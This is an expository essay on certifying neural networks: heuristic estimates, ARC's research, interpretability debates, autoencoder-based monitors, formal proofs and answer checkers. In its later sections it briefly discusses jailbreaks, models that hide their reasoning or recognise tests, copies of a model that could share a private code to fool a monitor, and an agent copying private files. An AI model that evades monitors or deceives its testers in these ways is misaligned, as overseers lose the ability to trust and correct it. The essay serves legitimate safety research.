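The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, both are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs. For N = 1,000,000, this gives about 5,200.

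But x and x + 2 are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and smaller corrections for other divisors raise the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. Using 1/ln x for each number x, instead of 1/ln N for all of them, raises it again, to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It predicts just as many pairs of primes, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the argument would assign a probability of 1 to infinitely many such pairs existing. The calculated probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the analyst has missed a connection between the numbers.

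Suppose two features in a network are each active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, both are active on 0.01% of inputs. If they always occur together, both are active on 1%, and if they never do, on none. The weights might show which case applies. For instance, two features that take input from the same earlier neuron are probably not independent.

Rare behaviour is much easier to estimate when the conditions that produce it are independent. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so all three occur together with probability 10⁻¹⁸. An analyst could estimate this by measuring each condition separately, which would take about three million samples, whereas waiting for the harmful output itself would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions share a cause, the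 probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

### What overlap does to an estimate

Even weak correlations matter for rare events. If two features are each active with probability p and have correlation ρ, then

P(both active) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, both are active on 0.109% of inputs, about 11 times the estimate under independence.

Overlap doesn't affect every estimate. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the terms are related, so an analyst can calculate the right answer's average lead without knowing how the rules overlap. A certifier needs to know how often that lead falls below zero, and this does depend on the correlations. If n small errors each have a typical size s and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has a typical size of

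s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a label error of 0.01 logits for each of the 3,200 arithmetic neurons, the typical total error is 0.6 logits if the errors are independent but about 3.2 if every pair has a correlation of 0.01. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in any single pair.

The error rate also depends on how the rules overlap. In the earlier example of 20 rules that each fail on 10% of inputs, assuming independence gave an error rate of 4.3%. If the rules are four groups of five copies, one group's failure is enough to cause an error, and the rate is 34.4% (1 − 0.9⁴). If all 20 are copies of one rule, the rate is 10%. Overlap can also make the default estimate too pessimistic. In the modular-addition networks of He and colleagues, the neurons' unwanted terms cancel, and an analyst who assumed independence would miss this.

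A valid new argument can make an estimate worse. If one connection raises the error rate and another lowers it by the same amount, an analyst who notices only the first will be further from the truth than one who notices neither. Christiano and colleagues expect any estimator, however good, to have this problem.

### Counting surprise in bits

An analyst who may add any connection needs some way to tell a real explanation from a collection of coincidences. The Center's method, surprise accounting, uses the formula

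total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Something with probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits, so a fact with an even chance of being true adds 1 bit. The first term counts what the analyst had to notice about the network, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts. A lower total means a better explanation.

The Center illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed two separate halves, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, and the analyst wants to know why.

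| What the analyst has noticed | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so noticing the gate leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125, which raises the chance of "true" to 78.125%. Noticing this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. Together with the last pattern, which adds 7 bits to the explanation, it shows that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true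 and the OR gate always outputs "true".

The correlations in a bag of heuristics also take bits to specify. Suppose a model correctly adds every pair of numbers from 1 to 300. There are 90,000 pairs and about 600 possible answers, so without an explanation the surprise is about 830,000 bits. If an analyst explains the model with 3,200 rules of 20 bits each, and the rules imply a 99% chance of getting each sum right, the rules take 64,000 bits and leave about 1,300 bits of surprise, for a total of about 65,300. For the 8,100 two-digit sums alone, the surprise without an explanation is only about 60,600 bits, so the same list would be worse than checking every sum.

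Recording whether the rules in each of the 5.1 million pairs are correlated, at 1 bit per pair, would make the explanation far longer than a list of all the answers. The analyst has to record only the correlations that matter most, or find a pattern that accounts for many of them at once, as in the circuit.

A long list of small rules is a good explanation on this account if it greatly reduces the total and no other explanation reduces it further. The Center accepts even a lookup table for memorised facts if nothing shorter exists. People don't need to understand the explanation. The Center expects that it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and plans to have an algorithm use it to calculate the estimate. A bag of heuristics might therefore have a good explanation even if no person could survey it.

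### Estimating rare outputs

Estimates from the weights would be most useful for low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in a random sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed each model random sequences of tokens, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and chose output tokens that the model produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured these rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

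Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common than under the original distribution p. It then weights each input x by p(x)/q(x), so an input that is 100 times as likely under q as under p has a weight of 1/100.

Another method relied on the presumption of independence. It split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combined the first part from every sample with the second part from every other, so 65,536 samples could yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

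Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally gave the better estimates. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, so it is likely to fail when those inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the other approach because it doesn't need to find any.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this approach has a weakness because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². Recombining their values would produce pairs that never occur, such as x = 0 with x² = 1, which could bias the estimate.

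### Beating sampling on random networks

In 2025 the Center adopted a more definite goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, an estimate calculated from a network's structure can be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* reported early progress, and *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several kinds of random mathematical problem.

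The most detailed results come from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Its method estimates the average output of MLPs with random, untrained weights over random inputs, without running the networks on any inputs. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the mean of each neuron's activation, how pairs of activations vary together, and similar statistics for larger groups. These statistics are called cumulants, and those beyond pairs measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). If the method tracks groups of up to K neurons in a network with n neurons per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

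The best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations when the network had 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers. With four hidden layers, the factor was 10 to 100. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked groups of four.

The advantage was greater for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, the method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, and its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, about 100 times lower than one in 5,695. At such probabilities, sampling was less accurate than always guessing zero.

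Operation counts make the method look somewhat more efficient than it currently is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that it often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. A more important limit for a certifier is that random weights are the easiest case for the presumption of independence, since training has not yet built any structure into them. In a trained network, a few relations among larger groups of neurons can matter a great deal, and the present method would leave them out. Overlapping heuristics could easily produce such relations.

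### Trained networks with fewer than 500 weights

The Alignment Research Center has made much less progress on trained networks. Its *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, describes small networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient than sampling |
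| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the inputs into regions where the output follows a linear formula. In two of these regions, the network is right only because two coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048. From this, they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, of which 22 come from the two near-equalities. The Center calls a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, and it considers it plausible that this network meets that standard.

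Checking regions one by one doesn't work for the largest network because it has too many regions. The researchers found that one neuron tracks roughly the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest, and they identified the roles of four others. Most of the remaining 11 neurons had denser connections. They built a more accurate network by hand from the same ideas, but they couldn't say how the approximations in their account of the trained network affected its accuracy. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described matching sampling on networks of this kind as surprisingly difficult. Llama3-8B has about 19 million times as many weights as the largest of the three networks.

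### Objections and replies

There is no agreed definition of a valid heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as never contradicting a proof it has received, but knew of no estimator with all six. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that a formal language for such arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics and that ARC had made little progress towards one. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) acknowledged that even "mechanistic", ARC's word for estimates of this kind, had no clear definition.

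The Center replies that, in practice, researchers can check estimates against sampling without settling the definition. This works for common events, and for rare ones if someone can do billions of runs. It doesn't help a certifier choose between two estimates of an event that nobody can observe.

The presumption of independence also gives no protection against deliberately hidden structure. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer could scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. The Center hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording structure as it forms. A certifier would then need access to the training run as well as the weights.

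The certifier might also have to take the explanation on trust. In *Competing with sampling*, the Center doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation, and argues that a procedure with proven accuracy across training runs would make verification unnecessary. The argument is reasonable if the certifier controls that procedure, but much weaker if a developer supplies the explanation.

Matolcsi also objects that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and it is unclear how to separate such brute facts from behaviour that needs explaining. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that the Center now aims to explain everything purely computational and to use samples only to learn facts about the data. Arithmetic largely avoids Matolcsi's objection because its inputs and correct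 answers are exactly defined.

It is unclear whether any of this will scale. Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could find explanations as it finds networks. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

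## Judging a claim that a network has been verified

A developer who announces that a network "has been verified" may have a proof, an estimate, a circuit or only a good test score. A certifier can find out which by asking five questions:

1. Which property did the developer establish?
2. Over which inputs?
3. For which exact weights?
4. What does the analysis leave unexplained?
5. Would a second analyst reach the same claim?

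The question about weights is the easiest to overlook. Developers often train a released model a little further, or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory, and either change produces a different network. They can prevent confusion by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if any weight does.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, so a certifier should ask how the analysis treated the part it left unexplained. A faithfulness test usually holds that part at its average, a compact proof assumes the worst case for it, and a heuristic estimate assumes that its errors are unrelated. These assumptions can produce very different numbers for the same network.

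To judge whether a second analyst would agree, it helps to know how easily the first could have said something else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. The explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. Suppose an account of an adding network gives a 90% chance of a right answer on some sums that the network gets wrong. An exception that changes this to a 90% chance of a wrong answer gains about 3.2 bits per sum. If the exception takes 20 bits to write down, it raises the score only if it corrects at least seven sums. An analyst who can keep finding exceptions that pay for themselves hasn't reached a stable explanation, and another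 analyst would probably stop somewhere else.

### Two claims compared

The first claim in this table is a common way to word a result like the one from Nikankin and colleagues. The second comes from proofs by Gross and colleagues about networks that pick the largest of four numbers.

| Question | "This circuit explains 96% of arithmetic performance" | "Accuracy is at least 95%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
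| Property | How close the right answer comes to being the circuit's top choice, relative to the full model | Share of inputs that the network gets right |
| Inputs | Sums with numbers up to 300 that the model had already answered correctly | All 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 |
| Weights | Llama3-8B | 151 small networks, whose bounds average 95.31% |
| Left unexplained | The model's mistakes, and everything outside the circuit | Parts that the proof assumes do the most harm possible |
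| Second analyst | Might well describe the mechanism differently | Would get the same bound by running the same program on the same weights |

A more accurate wording of the first claim would be "on sums that Llama3-8B gets right, the circuit keeps 0.96 of a score that measures how strongly the model favours the right answer." The measurement does not show that the circuit gets 96% of sums right, or that it accounts for 96% of what the model does with numbers, though most readers would take the original wording to mean one of these.

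The second claim means what most people would expect, but an average bound of 95.31% over 151 networks doesn't guarantee 95% for any particular one. Someone who wants to use one of these networks has to run the program on its weights and quote the result.

### Can researchers learn enough by looking inside?

Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for studying the insides of models, partly because testing them from outside is haphazard. He noted that people can find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) only by trying prompts until one works. If researchers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He also said that some safety-critical and financial businesses don't use AI because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour. This is a good argument that verification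 would be valuable, but it doesn't show that verification is possible.

Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 study of modular addition, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI systems highly reliable. He rejected that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The main difficulty is proving a negative, because a researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have missed one. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough to rule one out.

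Nanda doesn't expect tests from outside to be highly reliable either, and recommends combining them with interpretability, which he calls "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". Suppose one monitor misses 10% of a model's harmful actions and another misses 20%. Together they miss only 2% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the second also misses everything that the first misses. A monitor that reads activations may fail in different cases from one that reads the model's answers, so it could be worth having even if it is weaker.

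One reader of the essay proposed getting around the problem of proving a negative by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception in it. Someone replied that understanding 99.9% would involve a very long tail of heuristics, and that nobody knows what might emerge from combining many things that make sense individually.

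The arithmetic circuits in Llama3-8B support this objection. Most of their important neurons matched a simple rule, but the list of rules didn't show which sums the model would get wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more pessimistic. They argue that years of work on mechanisms have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame the field's flawed founding assumption, which is roughly that a system as complex as a large model can be reduced to mechanisms people can grasp. They would rather study larger patterns in a model's activity, much as a meteorologist studies storms without following every molecule. As a sign of growing doubt, they note that Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, tools for splitting a model's activations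 into separate features.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict that a small model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did, so "failed to provide insight" is too strong. The criticism is stronger against the hope of fully verifying a large model. Researchers have proved useful accuracy bounds only for very small networks, and the Alignment Research Center still had no adequate estimate for a trained network with 432 weights.

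In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Cammarata takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that networks looked tangled mainly because early studies used poor tools and an image model with design faults. With better designs and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of that image model became easy to interpret.

Cammarata also gives preliminary estimates for neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B. A pole is apparently one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures depend on how far an auditor looks into a neuron's weaker responses and on what counts as one job.

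If Cammarata is right, understanding a network's individual parts will be much easier than most researchers thought. A certifier would still have to work out what the parts do together, including when several fail on the same input.

### A theory of averages

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Simon and colleagues (April 2026) expect a similar theory for neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict broad quantities, such as a network's performance on new data. They hope it will relate to the study of mechanisms in deep learning as physics relates to biology.

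Simon and colleagues' best evidence for such a theory is that parts of it already work. For example, simple formulas predict how a model's performance improves with its size and its amount of training data. Older mathematical guarantees applied to much simpler models and can't explain why large networks do so well on new examples. The group therefore prefers accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

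That choice limits what a certifier can take from the theory. A correct prediction of a network's average accuracy wouldn't show which inputs the network gets wrong. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory shouldn't describe everything, and compare a complete description to a map as large as the world.

But the theory could help certifiers indirectly. Heuristic estimates depend on the assumption that leftover errors are unrelated, and analysts currently have little basis for assuming this about a trained network. A theory of training might show when the assumption is safe. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety among their goals, but they haven't yet provided them.

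### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and describe how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that the team had moved away from this goal over the previous year and now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

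The change came partly because complete accounts of mechanisms have proved difficult, and partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one of the outside methods Nanda found most promising in 2025, having a second model read the first one's written reasoning.

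The team has had more success with tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

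But a false description would earn just as high a reward if the two copies used a word in a private sense that both could decode. Starting both as copies of an ordinary language model probably encourages them to keep the usual meanings, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool produced signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

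Lindsey says that such tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is a sensible way to use them, because a suspicious description gives investigators something to check even though a harmless one can't establish that the model is doing nothing wrong.

### Proofs about a model of the world

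Another programme tries to get guarantees without first explaining how the network works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

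The best argument for this approach is that testers can examine only the situations they think of, while a proof covers every situation in the world model, including rare ones and those a deceptive system might wait for.

Critics answer that writing the specification and the world model is the hard part. Engineers can state that a collision-avoidance network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. They would find it much harder to define "do not manipulate the user", or to write equations for how people will react to an email. If b is the proven limit on the chance of harm within the world model, and w is the chance that the world model leaves out something important, then

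chance of harm ≤ b + w

With b at one in a million and w at 1%, the limit is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

Supporters of verifying a system against a world model can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a road will be can prove that a braking system works for every level of grip in a wide range. This makes the model less likely to be wrong about the road, but a range that is too wide includes conditions in which no brakes would work, so no proof is possible. The method therefore looks most promising for narrow systems with well-understood physics and least promising for a general assistant.

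### Checking the answer instead

For some tasks, a certifier can ignore the network and check each answer. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, however the factors were found. A short program can check a taxi route against a street map, or an Othello move against the rules, and reject it if it is illegal.

Mathematical proofs are the most important example. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small part of it, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of new mathematical results in a form that Lean could check. Mathematicians can rely on such a proof without knowing how the network found it, even if it used a bag of heuristics for every step.

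People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Someone who forgot this could state a conjecture wrongly, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so experts can read them closely.

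A reliable checker also makes an unreliable network useful. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A network that is right only 1% of the time would have a 99.3% chance of finding a correct answer within 500 attempts. The failed attempts use computing time but don't make the accepted answer less certain.

This works only if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. Programmers often check code with a set of tests, which some faulty programs will pass. Suppose a network writes 10,000 programs, of which 100 are correct, and the tests pass all the correct ones and 1% of the rest. The tests accept 100 correct programs and 99 faulty ones, so a user who picks an accepted program at random has almost an even chance of getting a faulty one.

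A calculator is the obvious way to check a network's addition, but it makes the network unnecessary. A developer could instead have a model write an addition program and prove that the program is correct, as Hoare did for division. The proof would apply to a short program that people can read, and it would cover numbers of any length.

### Tasks without a checker

Many tasks that people give to AI systems have no such checker. A program can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the original document, but no program can prove that the summary includes everything important. Nobody has a formal definition of good legal advice. A doctor may learn only months later whether a diagnosis was right, and a forecaster also has to wait.

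Checking an AI agent's action afterwards is also of little use if the harm can't be undone, which may be the case when the agent sends a payment or deletes a file. Developers can require approval before certain actions, but whoever approves them must be able to predict their effects, which again requires a model of the world.

Checking the answer also leaves the rest of the system's behaviour unchecked. An agent could produce a valid proof while also copying private files, and Lean would accept the proof. Sometimes the certifier needs to know about the computation itself, for instance whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. A model that is pretending could give the same answers throughout the test as a well-behaved one, so checking the answers could not tell them apart.
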